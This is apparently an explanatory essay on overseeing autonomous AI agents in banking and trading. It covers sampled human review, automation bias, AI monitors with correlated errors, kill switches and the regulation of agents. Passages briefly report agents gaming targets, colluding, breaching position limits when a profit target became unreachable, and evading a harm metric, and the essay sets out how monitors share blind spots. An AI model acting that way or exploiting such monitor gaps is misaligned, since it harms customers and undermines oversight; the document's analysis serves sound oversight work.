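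If the agent started making ten more of these mistakes a day, the daily alarm would sound on fewer than one day in ten. An alarm on the five-day total, set the same way, would catch the change in its first week a little more than half the time. An alarm on the 20-day total would almost certainly catch it, but by then the agent would have made 200 extra mistakes.

Drift monitoring also misses any harm that leaves no record. For example, a customer who gets a slightly worse exchange rate than she should won't send the payment back, so the harm goes unrecorded.

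### Human review and its limits

A person can notice that a payment meets the target and breaks no coded rule but still isn't what the customer wanted. Human review therefore addresses both badly chosen targets and limits that nobody coded. The FSB distinguishes three roles for people overseeing an agent. A human in the loop approves every decision, a "human on the loop" steps in periodically or when something looks wrong, and a "human in command" decides how much autonomy the agent gets.

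At five minutes each, approving 10,000 payments would occupy 104 people for a full working day, which would remove most of the reason for having an agent. The bank might instead check a random 2%, or 200 payments.

Suppose 0.1% of the payments are bad, which makes ten a day, and the reviewers never err. Each bad payment has a 98% chance of escaping the sample, so the chance that all ten escape is 0.98¹⁰, or about 82%. The reviewers have only an 18% chance of catching even one of them that day. On average they need five or six days to make their first catch, and by then the agent has made about 55 bad payments. Checking more helps, but slowly:

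| Share of payments checked | Full-time reviewers | Chance of catching at least one that day | Bad payments caught, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2 | 18% | 0.2 |
| 10% | 10 | 65% | 1 |
| 26% | 27 | 95% | 2.6 |
| 100% | 104 | 100% | 10 |

Random checks are much better at revealing a persistent fault than at stopping a particular bad payment. If two reviewers check a random 2% of payments for 20 days, and 200 payments in that period are bad, they have about a 98% chance of finding at least one. They would catch more if software sent them the 2% that looked riskiest. If half the bad payments were in that group, they would catch about five a day. But the software flags only the kinds of problem that someone has anticipated, so the bank would still want to check a few payments at random.

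Human reviewers make more mistakes when a machine has already given a recommendation. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had students monitor gauges in a simulated cockpit, some with a computer aid that they knew was imperfect. When the aid did not report a problem, students using it responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for those without it. When the aid gave wrong advice that the gauges contradicted, students followed it about 65% of the time.

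Training reduces deference to AI suggestions but doesn't remove it. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) gave 27 radiologists suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The most experienced radiologists were right 82% of the time when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. For the least experienced, the figures were 80% and 20%.

There is less evidence from finance. Green and Chen (2019), in *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, asked online workers to predict loan defaults with an algorithm's help. The workers couldn't reliably judge how accurate the algorithm was and didn't adjust how much they relied on it. Loan officers might do better. People can also rely on an algorithm too little. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey found in *Algorithm Aversion* (2015) that people who had watched an algorithm err often abandoned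 it, even when it was still more accurate than a person.

Deference is the more likely problem with the payments agent. Two reviewers who together check 200 payments a day will see a bad one about once a week, so they get little practice at rejecting payments. If they miss half the bad payments, their chance of catching one on a given day falls from 18% to about 10%. The FSB recommended looking for reviewers who approve everything, but a careful reviewer will also approve nearly everything if nearly all the payments are fine. The bank could tell careful reviewers from deferential ones by planting known errors in the queue and counting how many each reviewer finds.

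Institutions may make better use of people by having them review fewer, larger decisions. Another FSB case study describes a bank whose agent looks for new patterns of fraud among more than 80 million signals a day. The agent proposes detection rules but doesn't block payments itself, and the fraud team approves each rule before it takes effect. The agent has helped write or update three-quarters of the bank's card fraud rules, and fraud losses fell by more than 20% in a year, though other measures may have contributed. The team can give each rule proper attention because there are far fewer rules than payments. But a bad rule, once approved, affects every payment it covers.

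### Using AI to monitor AI

Software can check every one of 10,000 payments, so banks have a reason to use a second AI system to review the first. The Financial Stability Board expects that some AI agents will need this kind of review, since people can't follow hundreds of steps in real time. The Asian Banker's *Financial Stability Board points banks towards AI monitoring AI* reports that some securities regulators are experimenting with the same idea, which the International Organization of Securities Commissions calls "AI as a judge".

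Suppose an institution handles 10,000 payments a day, ten of them bad, and a monitor catches 90% of the bad ones and wrongly flags 1% of the good ones. Each day it flags about 109 payments, nine of them bad, and misses one bad payment. A person who checks the flagged payments will find that about one in twelve is bad, compared with one in a thousand in a random sample.

The main weakness is that the agent and its monitor may make the same mistakes. If the agent misreads an ambiguous instruction, a monitor built on a similar model may misread it too. Suppose five of the ten bad payments come from shared misunderstandings. The monitor misses all five and catches 90% of the rest, so an average of 5.5 bad payments get through instead of one. A second monitor of the same kind would reduce that only to about 5.05, but the bank's reports would show two monitors and very few alarms.

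Buying the monitoring model from a different vendor helps less than one might hope, because models from different companies can make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim et al., 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models both answered incorrectly, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Larger and more accurate models had especially similar errors, even when they came from different companies. The questions were mostly exam-style, so the rate for payment decisions could be quite different.

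The bank can also make the monitor work differently from the agent. The FSB notes that comparing two models is most helpful when the second uses different data or methods. The payments monitor could read the customer's original instruction instead of the agent's summary of it, and a simple program could compare the amount with the customer's past payments. This program will miss many things that a language model would notice, but it is unlikely to misunderstand an instruction in the same way as the agent.

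### Switching the agent off

When an alarm sounds, staff may want to use the kill switch, which should reject the agent's new requests, cancel pending ones and withdraw its access, using software that the agent can't alter. It is the main remedy when an agent is doing damage faster than staff can diagnose the problem. In the June draft, the FSB acknowledged that an agent's unauthorised actions may be difficult or impossible for people to override or correct. Stephen T, an individual who responded to the consultation, therefore asked it to recommend that firms test whether they can deactivate their agents.

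An off switch may fail because only the vendor can operate it, or because it stops the agent but not the other agents it has started. Managers may also hesitate to use it. Suppose stopping the agent costs £200,000 in compensation for late payments, and there is a 10% chance that the agent is about to lose £5 million. The expected loss from carrying on is £500,000, so the manager should stop the agent. But nine times out of ten she will seem to have wasted £200,000. The bank can reduce this hesitation by triggering the switch automatically or by promising not to punish false alarms.

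Switching the agent off can leave its work unfinished. Suppose it had just bought €6 million for payments it hadn't yet sent. The bank now loses €60,000 for every 1% the euro falls, and somebody has to decide whether to keep the euros or sell them.

Another 300 payments have left the customers' accounts but haven't reached the recipients. For some of these, the agent had sent the request and was waiting for confirmation, so staff don't know whether the payment went through. They may pay twice if they resend the request, but a supplier may go unpaid if they don't. The bank can avoid some of these problems by giving every request a unique reference, so that the payment system can reject duplicates.

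The FSB also counts controls gentler than an immediate shutdown as kill switches, including those that hand work over to people in stages. A payments agent, for example, could refuse new instructions but complete the payments it had started. That would be sensible if the agent had only become slow, but if an attacker controlled it, the attacker's payments would also go through. Banks should decide in advance how to respond to each type of fault, since staff may have only minutes to choose.

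### Doing the work without it

Suppose a bank stops an AI agent that makes the 10,000 payments its customers request each day. Forty clerks used to do this work, each handling 250 payments a day, but the bank has kept only six of them. They can make 1,500 payments a day, so the backlog grows by 8,500 a day.

The clerks may also have lost some skill. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied doctors at four Polish clinics who had begun using AI to find growths during colonoscopies. In colonoscopies done without AI, the doctors found growths in 28% of patients before the clinics introduced it and in 22% afterwards. The study wasn't a randomised experiment, so other changes may explain part of the fall. DIGIT reports that the FSB's final report also identifies deskilling as a risk.

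A bank can help staff maintain their skills by having them do the work by hand on, say, one day a month, though this reduces the savings from using the agent. The FSB suggested that firms plan for losing an important AI supplier by lining up another or preparing to do the work manually. GFMA replied that firms may have little ability to replace AI systems, and that expectations about exit plans should be realistic. GFMA is probably right that replacement is difficult, but a bank that can't manage without an agent will also be slow to use the kill switch.

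When the bank retires the agent, it withdraws the agent's access, archives the logs, deletes data it no longer has reason to keep, and checks whether other systems depend on the agent. Otherwise, a forgotten system may start acting again in ways the bank has not approved, as Knight Capital's disused function did. GFMA asked the FSB for a case study on retiring AI systems because industry practice is still developing.

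### The FSB's twelve practices

The FSB's final report, published on 15 October 2026, recommends twelve practices. The first four cover the whole organisation and the other eight cover each AI system from design to retirement. DIGIT summarises them, and the table shortens them further:

| Practice | What the institution should do |
|---|---|
| 1. Strategic direction and oversight | Fit AI use to its strategy and appetite for risk |
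| 2. Governance and accountability | Make clear who is responsible for AI |
| 3. AI risk management | Add AI to existing risk frameworks and keep records of its use |
| 4. Organisational adaptability | Update controls and skills as AI changes |
| 5. Risk assessment | Assess each use before deployment and afterwards |
| 6. Technology selection | Choose systems that suit the need and the risk |
| 7. Data governance | Keep data accurate, complete and secure |
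| 8. Explainability and transparency | Prefer explainable models where appropriate and add controls elsewhere |
| 9. Performance management | Test and monitor systems regularly |
| 10. Human oversight | Match supervision to risk, complexity and autonomy |
| 11. Cyber and ICT security | Prepare for attacks that use or target AI |
| 12. Third-party risk management | Manage dependence on outside AI providers |

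The twelve practices in the Financial Stability Board's draft are voluntary, and firms can adapt them to their size and risks. Freas, Werry and Simon (2026), in *The FSB’s Sound Practices for Responsible AI Adoption*, still expected the draft to influence supervisors, because it brought together what major financial regulators were already starting to expect. But the draft set no minimum share of decisions for people to check and no maximum time for stopping an agent, so two banks could follow all twelve practices and have very different degrees of control.

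The FSB's final version is stricter about agents than the draft. According to The Express Tribune's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* (2026), it calls for more intensive human oversight of higher-risk uses and clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must seek human approval. The draft had already suggested that people approve an agent's high-risk actions, so this is a change of degree. DIGIT reports that the FSB also revised its advice on documentation, transparency and outside suppliers.

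The FSB removed its advice to treat agents as "synthetic employees", which GFMA had opposed. In the final text, the FSB instead warns that agents don't reason like humans and "may interpret pre-defined goals in unexpected ways", as The Express Tribune reports. The comparison was partly useful, because an agent, like an employee, needs its own identity and a limit on what it can approve. But it could encourage managers to assume that an agent will fill gaps in an instruction as a sensible colleague would.

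GFMA generally supported the practices but worried that supervisors would treat the examples in them as requirements. It opposed any wording that implied humans would oversee every use, and argued that automated alerts and independent tests can work better than manual review when the risk is low. It also said banks may lack the bargaining power to get the contract terms the FSB recommended, and that the authorities should treat dependence on a few AI providers as a problem for the whole financial system.

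Arithmetic supports GFMA's position on human review, since two people checking 2% of payments will stop hardly any of the bad ones. GFMA's argument that firms are best placed to decide how to assess each system's materiality is less convincing. A higher materiality rating brings more testing and closer oversight, so a firm has a reason to keep its ratings low, much as German banks had a reason to report low default estimates.

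## What financial regulators require and what they are considering

The FSB's twelve practices are voluntary, but firms that trade by computer also face binding rules. Regulators wrote most of these rules in the years around the Flash Crash, with fixed programs in mind. The rules apply to AI systems too, because they cover automated orders of any kind.

### Rules on automated trading

The SEC's market access rule has applied to US brokers since 2011. A broker that can send orders to an exchange must have software that checks every order, including orders from customers, before it is sent. The software must reject an order that would take the customer or the broker over a preset financial limit, has an unreasonable price or size, or looks like a duplicate. The broker must control these checks itself, and its chief executive must certify each year that the checks comply with the rule. The SEC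 brought its first case under this rule against Knight Capital, whose $2 million limit couldn't block an order.

In the European Union, technical standards in force since 2018 set more detailed rules for how a firm runs its algorithms. The firm must be able to cancel all its unfilled orders on every exchange at once, which the standards call "kill functionality". It must know which algorithm and which trader, desk or client each order came from. Staff must monitor trading in real time, with alerts that arrive within five seconds. The firm must test an algorithm before using it, and someone chosen by senior management must approve its launch and any substantial update.

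Cancelling orders doesn't reverse completed trades. If Knight had used a kill function after ten minutes, it would still have held about $1.5 billion of unwanted positions, assuming they built up at an even pace.

Firms will find the approval requirement harder to apply to AI. They know when their own programmers change a fixed program, but a reinforcement learner that keeps learning changes after every trade, and a vendor can alter the language model behind an agent without telling the firm. Continuous learning becomes impractical if every such change counts as a substantial update, but if none does, the original approval will soon have little bearing on the system in use.

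Circuit breakers apply to the whole market. US stock exchanges stop trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7% below the previous day's close, for another 15 minutes at 13%, and for the rest of the day at 20%. The first two halts don't apply near the end of the day. EU law requires each exchange to be able to halt trading after a large price move but lets the exchange set the thresholds.

All these controls measure orders or prices, so a system can satisfy them while pursuing the wrong objective. The simulated Q-learners that earned nearly as much as a cartel would have passed easily, because they placed modest orders in a calm market. An agent that bought a few thousand shares on an illegal merger tip would also have passed. The EU standards come closest to addressing objectives, because a firm's tests must show that its algorithm doesn't behave in unintended ways or contribute to disorderly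 trading. But the firm designs the tests, and the language models that kept to a position limit until their profit target became unreachable would have passed any test that didn't include that situation.

### American model guidance leaves out agents

Banks also use models to lend and to measure risk, and supervisors publish guidance on managing these models. On 17 April 2026, three US agencies replaced guidance from 2011, according to the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). The agencies were the Federal Reserve, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits.

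The Federal Reserve's new *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* advises banks to define each model's purpose, have independent experts challenge the model, and compare its output with what later happens. A footnote excludes generative and agentic AI because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin to bank executives, confirms the exclusion. The guidance still covers other machine learning, such as a typical credit model.

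The footnote refers banks to their own risk management and governance practices for the excluded systems. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell reads this to mean that agents are still subject to supervision, under the expectations that apply to banks in general.

The exclusion has a limited effect because the guidance isn't enforceable even for the models it covers. The agencies won't criticise a bank merely for departing from it. They can act if poor management of model risk leads to a violation of law or an unsafe practice, and they could also act over a badly managed agent. But banks and examiners lack an agreed description of how to validate an agent. The agencies had some reason not to extend the old one to agents, since approval before first use gives less assurance about a system that keeps changing.

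The guidance also excludes rule-based software that isn't based on statistical, economic or financial theory. It therefore omits both the simplest systems a bank might use, such as an order router like Knight's, and the most complicated. It is unclear whether the guidance covers a reinforcement learner that trades by itself, because it doesn't define "agentic".

The agencies expect the guidance to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. In April the OCC wrote that the agencies planned to request information on banks' use of AI, including agents, "in the near future".

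### Britain, Singapore and the securities regulators

The UK's Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks and insurers, took a broader approach in its 2023 principles on model risk. The principles cover models with qualitative as well as numerical output, so they can apply to a language model that drafts credit assessments. The PRA also asks banks to consider similar controls for complex rule-based methods that don't qualify as models, and to make one senior manager responsible for the whole framework. In a letter to Parliament, *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*, Breeden (2026) described the principles as technology-neutral but written with AI in mind, and said the Bank intended to build on them in 2026.

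The guidelines that the Monetary Authority of Singapore proposed in November 2025 are more explicit. They cover generative AI and agents by name and would apply to all financial institutions. An institution would rate each use of AI by its potential impact, its complexity and how heavily the institution relies on it. Rating reliance is useful for agents because a simple agent that acts alone may need closer control than a complicated model that only advises.

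FINRA, the industry body that oversees US brokers, relies on its existing rules, which it intends to apply whatever technology a firm uses. In *Emerging Trend in GenAI*, Ruppert lists several risks of agents, including acting beyond their authority and taking so many steps that nobody can trace the outcome. He also warns that a poorly designed reward could lead an agent to harm investors, firms or markets. Few regulatory documents describe the risk of a badly chosen target so directly, but his article creates no new requirements.

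| Guidance | Does it cover generative AI and agents? | What force does it have? |
|---|---|---|
| US banking agencies, April 2026 | No | Not enforceable in itself |
| UK model risk principles, 2023 | Yes, if they meet a broad definition of a model | Supervisors expect banks to follow it |
| Singapore's proposed guidelines, November 2025 | Yes, by name | Not law, but compliance can affect the authority's view of an institution |
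| FINRA's rules | Yes, like any other technology | Binding on member firms |

There is no comparable global standard. The International Organization of Securities Commissions published an AI toolkit for supervisors in May 2026, but the FCA's Mills Review describes both the toolkit and the FSB's practices as initial resources. A toolkit can help national regulators ask similar questions, but it doesn't bind firms.

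### What examiners ask banks

American examiners have been asking about AI agents even though the guidance doesn't cover them. In June, one unnamed source said that AI is discussed in every bank examination, according to The Financial Express' *US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies*. The Daily Record (2026) reported that examiners asked about guardrails, kill switches and who had authority to intervene. They also asked how banks checked their vendors' subcontractors and whether the banks could leave a vendor after a security breach.

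By October regulators were asking more pointed questions. *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026) reported that three US regulators were asking banks whether they could control increasingly autonomous systems, whether they used Chinese-developed AI, and whether agents took part in cyber defence. A Chinese summary, CFi.CN's *监管加紧围堵AI自主代理风险 银行金融稳定承压* (2026), lists more detailed questions about whether agents have clear boundaries, how banks monitor and approve their actions, whether anyone can audit the trail of decisions, and how quickly staff can shut an agent down. According to the summary, the regulators are mainly gathering information and have issued no binding new rules so far.

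These questions are sensible, and Knight Capital would have struggled to answer most of them. But none of the reported questions is about what target an agent is optimizing for, or what that target leaves out. A bank could have firm boundaries, a full audit trail and a fast off switch for an agent that was steadily giving customers slightly worse exchange rates.

Written answers are also weak evidence that a control works. An examiner learns much less from a firm's statement that it has a kill switch than from the date of the last test, how long the shutdown took and what happened to the unfinished work.

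State supervisors are developing their own approach. According to *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026), they oversee about 79% of US banks, and their umbrella group has published questions, document lists and risk tiers that examiners may use. Many of these banks are small, so examiners could use these materials at institutions for which the federal guidance has little relevance.

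Officials and commentators disagree on whether examiners need anything more. Harker (2026) argues in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI* that they already have usable tools. State attorneys general want Congress to move in the opposite direction from the federal agencies that left agents out of their guidance (Pape, 2026, *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system*). More narrowly, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee wants regulators to scrap recent policies that make it harder for examiners to criticise banks (Law360, *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*). This matters for agents in particular because, if the guidance isn't enforceable and examiners need more evidence before they criticise, a bank can give a poor answer about its agents with little consequence.

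### Who answers for an agent

If an AI trading agent at a British bank places large orders that it plans to cancel, and prices move, the bank is accountable to the Financial Conduct Authority. The senior manager in charge of trading may also be personally accountable, even if she never saw the orders. The agent can't be sued or prosecuted because AI systems have no legal personality.

Under the senior managers regime, however, the regulator can hold her responsible only if it shows that the breach happened in her area and that she didn't take the steps a person in her position could reasonably have taken to prevent it. Those steps might include testing the agent in a simulator where its orders move prices, connecting its limits to software that can block orders, and acting on warnings. If she did all that and the agent still misled the market, the regulator could fine the bank without holding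 any individual responsible.

The FCA's Mills Review examines how well the regime for holding managers accountable works as people hand over more of each decision to AI. It finds that the regime works effectively as long as a person makes the decision, even on an AI system's recommendation. Oversight becomes harder once the AI prepares actions for a person to authorise. When the AI acts by itself within limits and a person only monitors the results, the manager remains accountable but has fewer ways to influence those results, and she may struggle to show that she had meaningful control.

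No firm contributing to the review said that this model of accountability should change, but many wanted to know what counts as "reasonable steps" for an autonomous system. Clearer guidance would help, but a manager who has completed every item on a precise list has less reason to look for problems the list omits.

The Mills Review argues that holding a manager personally accountable also makes her firm less likely to treat penalties as a cost of doing business.

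### When a vendor supplies the model

Outsourcing a system doesn't transfer responsibility for it. In 2018 the British bank TSB moved its customers to a new IT system built by a sister company, and many of them couldn't use their accounts. In 2023 the PRA fined TSB's former chief information officer £81,620 for failing to take reasonable steps to manage the risks of relying on that supplier.

He could at least have demanded more evidence from a company in the same group. A bank that rents a language model may not have that influence over its vendor. The Federal Reserve accepts in its guidance that vendors may withhold a model's code, data or methods, but it still advises banks to validate the model. For a conventional credit model, a bank can partly do this by comparing predictions with repayments. Validation is harder for an agent whose vendor changes the underlying model every few months.

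The UK has a separate regime for suppliers that much of the financial system depends on. The Treasury can designate a company as a *critical third party*, and the financial regulators then oversee the services it provides to the sector. The rules are in place, but Breeden told Parliament that the Treasury had not designated any companies by 1 April 2026. According to the Bank of England, the FPC still thought in November that it was important to continue implementing the regime.

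The EU moved faster, and in November 2025 its financial supervisors designated 19 technology companies under a similar law. They included the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, but not OpenAI or Anthropic.

Designation would also leave a gap, because the UK regime deals with failures and disruption of services. Suppose a vendor updates a model that 40 banks use, and the new version is 1% more likely to misread an instruction. The service stays online, but all 40 banks have lost a little control at once. A regulator might treat this as a disruption if the damage grew large enough, but probably not at first. The Mills Review notes that regulators may not know how many firms depend on one model. It recommends that the FCA consider asking the government to extend its powers over critical third parties, which currently cover only systemic problems.

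### "Wait and see"

In January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee accused the UK authorities of taking a "wait and see" approach to AI in finance. It wanted the Bank of England and the FCA to run stress tests specific to AI, and the Treasury to designate the major AI and cloud providers by the end of the year.

Breeden rejected the description. In her reply, she cited the model risk principles, regular surveys, a consortium of experts, meetings with chief risk officers and work on simulated markets. She argued that adoption of advanced AI didn't yet pose a systemic risk, and said the Bank would "not hesitate to act when justified".

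Most of the items the Bank lists in its reply are ways of gathering information. Breeden agreed that stress tests were valuable but did not promise one dedicated to AI. Instead, the Bank would use AI scenarios to inform its broader stress tests and add them to cyber and operational exercises. The reply shows that the Bank was paying attention to the issue, but the committee's criticism still has some force because the Bank had committed to little action.

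Waiting can be reasonable while so few firms let agents act with broad autonomy, because a detailed rule written now would rest on very little experience. But rules take time. The EU's algorithmic trading standards took effect more than seven years after the Flash Crash. In her June speech, Breeden noted that in 2024 the length of the software tasks that leading models could complete was doubling about every four months. If that pace continued, a rule that took two years to write would apply to agents that could complete tasks 64 times as long as when drafting began.

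At this speed, detailed rules about agents would soon be out of date, which strengthens the case for powers that don't depend on the details. The Mills Review recommends one such measure, a protocol that authorities would rehearse and that would settle in advance who does what when an AI failure affects many firms. Otherwise it largely favours keeping the existing framework, which it finds sound, and recommends that the FCA track how much autonomy firms give their systems and clarify the rules as needed. The FCA's board still has to decide which recommendations to adopt.

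### Should the rules mention AI at all?

Technology-neutral rules have worked well in some respects. The market access rule doesn't mention language models, but it requires a broker to stop an oversized order from one. It also applied to the orders sent by Knight's old code. A rule limited to AI would not have covered Knight, and it would give firms a reason to argue that their systems aren't AI.

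A rule can be neutral about technology and still assume that a person makes the decisions. US law on futures trading defines spoofing as placing an order with the intent to cancel it before execution. Prosecutors can look for a human trader's intent in his messages, but a reinforcement learner that discovers the same tactic has no messages and may have no intent in the legal sense. The EU's market abuse law is easier to apply because it also covers orders that are likely to give misleading signals, regardless of the trader's intent. US lawmakers could fix their definition in the same way without mentioning AI.

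The same approach would help with collusion, where a legal case mostly depends on showing that competitors communicated. It is harder to apply there, because a rule against the effect alone would punish firms that had independently decided to trade cautiously.

### A market-wide stop for AI

Breeden considers it unrealistic to have a human in the loop for every action, and she has gone further than most regulators in suggesting what might replace one. One of the two possibilities she raised for research is a guardrail, similar to a circuit breaker or kill switch, that would limit or stop trading across the market if faulty AI models caused a meltdown.

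She didn't specify who would trigger it or on what signal. A large fall in prices is the obvious signal, and existing circuit breakers already use it, but it doesn't identify the cause. In March 2020, price falls during the pandemic triggered the 7% breaker and halted US share trading on four days. A rule that stopped AI trading after such a fall would have applied on all four days, without any evidence of a fault.

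The authorities could instead look for a sign that AI was responsible, such as heavy selling by systems that share a model. EU rules require firms to record which algorithm made each decision, but not which language model the algorithm uses, so regulators would need a register linking algorithms to models. They would also have to combine records from many firms and reach a conclusion within minutes, whereas Knight's own staff failed to diagnose a single program in 45 minutes.

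Stopping only the AI systems could also make a fall worse. Imagine two markets that look identical from outside. In each, traders want to sell 4,000 contracts a minute and buy 3,500, so there is excess selling of 500:

| | People sell / buy | AI systems sell / buy | Excess selling before the stop | After AI systems stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Market A | 1,000 / 1,000 | 3,000 / 2,500 | 500 | 0 |
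| Market B | 2,000 / 1,000 | 2,000 / 2,500 | 500 | 1,000 |

In market A the stop ends the imbalance. In market B the AI systems were buying more than they sold, so removing them doubles the excess selling and leaves buyers for only 1,000 contracts. Whoever triggers the stop has to know which market it is. Some firms would also be left with half of a hedged position and no system to manage the rest.

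Traders may also react before a stop takes effect. In January 2016 China introduced a rule that halted trading for 15 minutes if a leading share index fell 5% and closed the market for the day if it fell 7%. The market reached both thresholds on the first day and again three days later, when trading closed within about two minutes of resuming. The authorities suspended the rule that night. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Hui Chen and co-authors, 2024) uses a theoretical model to explain how an approaching halt can make prices more volatile and the halt itself more likely. AI agents that could read the rule and trade in milliseconds might well rush to sell faster than people do.

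Other halts have gone better. The five-second pause in the Flash Crash gave buyers time to return, and none of the four halts in March 2020 led to a second one that day. These halts applied to everyone, and the American thresholds were much further apart than China's. When prices fall fast, a short automatic pause for all traders therefore looks safer than stopping AI alone. Exchanges can trigger it at a threshold agreed beforehand, without first having to find the cause.

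A stop aimed at AI makes more sense for a slower problem with a known source. If a vendor discovered that yesterday's update made its model misread company accounts, regulators could tell firms to return to the previous version or take the affected agents offline in stages. The Mills Review's protocol could sensibly set out who gives that instruction. The protocol would have to include foreign authorities, since firms in New York and Frankfurt would probably be trading with the same model.

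### Agents with public goals

Breeden's other possibility is that agents' objectives could include public policy goals, such as keeping markets stable. A developer might do this by scoring an agent on

profit − λ × estimated harm to the market

where λ sets how much the harm counts. Suppose selling a large holding immediately would save a fund £2 million and cost other investors £5 million. An agent with λ at zero sells. With λ above 0.4, the penalty exceeds £2 million and the agent waits.

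The fund's managers would have little reason to set λ that high. Their clients pay them to protect the £2 million, and the law often requires them to act in those clients' interests. If rival agents sell anyway, the price falls and the fund loses money without protecting anyone. A regulator would therefore have to impose the goal on every large trader at once.

Someone would also have to measure "harm to the market", and that measure would be another target standing in for an objective. If it were the fall in price during the minute after a trade, an agent could lower its harm score by spreading its sales over an hour, even if other investors were no better off. A strong penalty could also do damage, because prices are supposed to fall on bad news, and agents that did not sell during a decline would leave the remaining investors paying too much.

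Regulators already pursue stability by requiring banks to have enough capital and limiting how much some funds can borrow, without changing what traders want. A fund with less debt is less likely to have to sell in a falling market, whether a person or an AI agent manages it. These limits are cruder than a well-designed objective would be, but a supervisor can check compliance from the accounts without understanding the agent.
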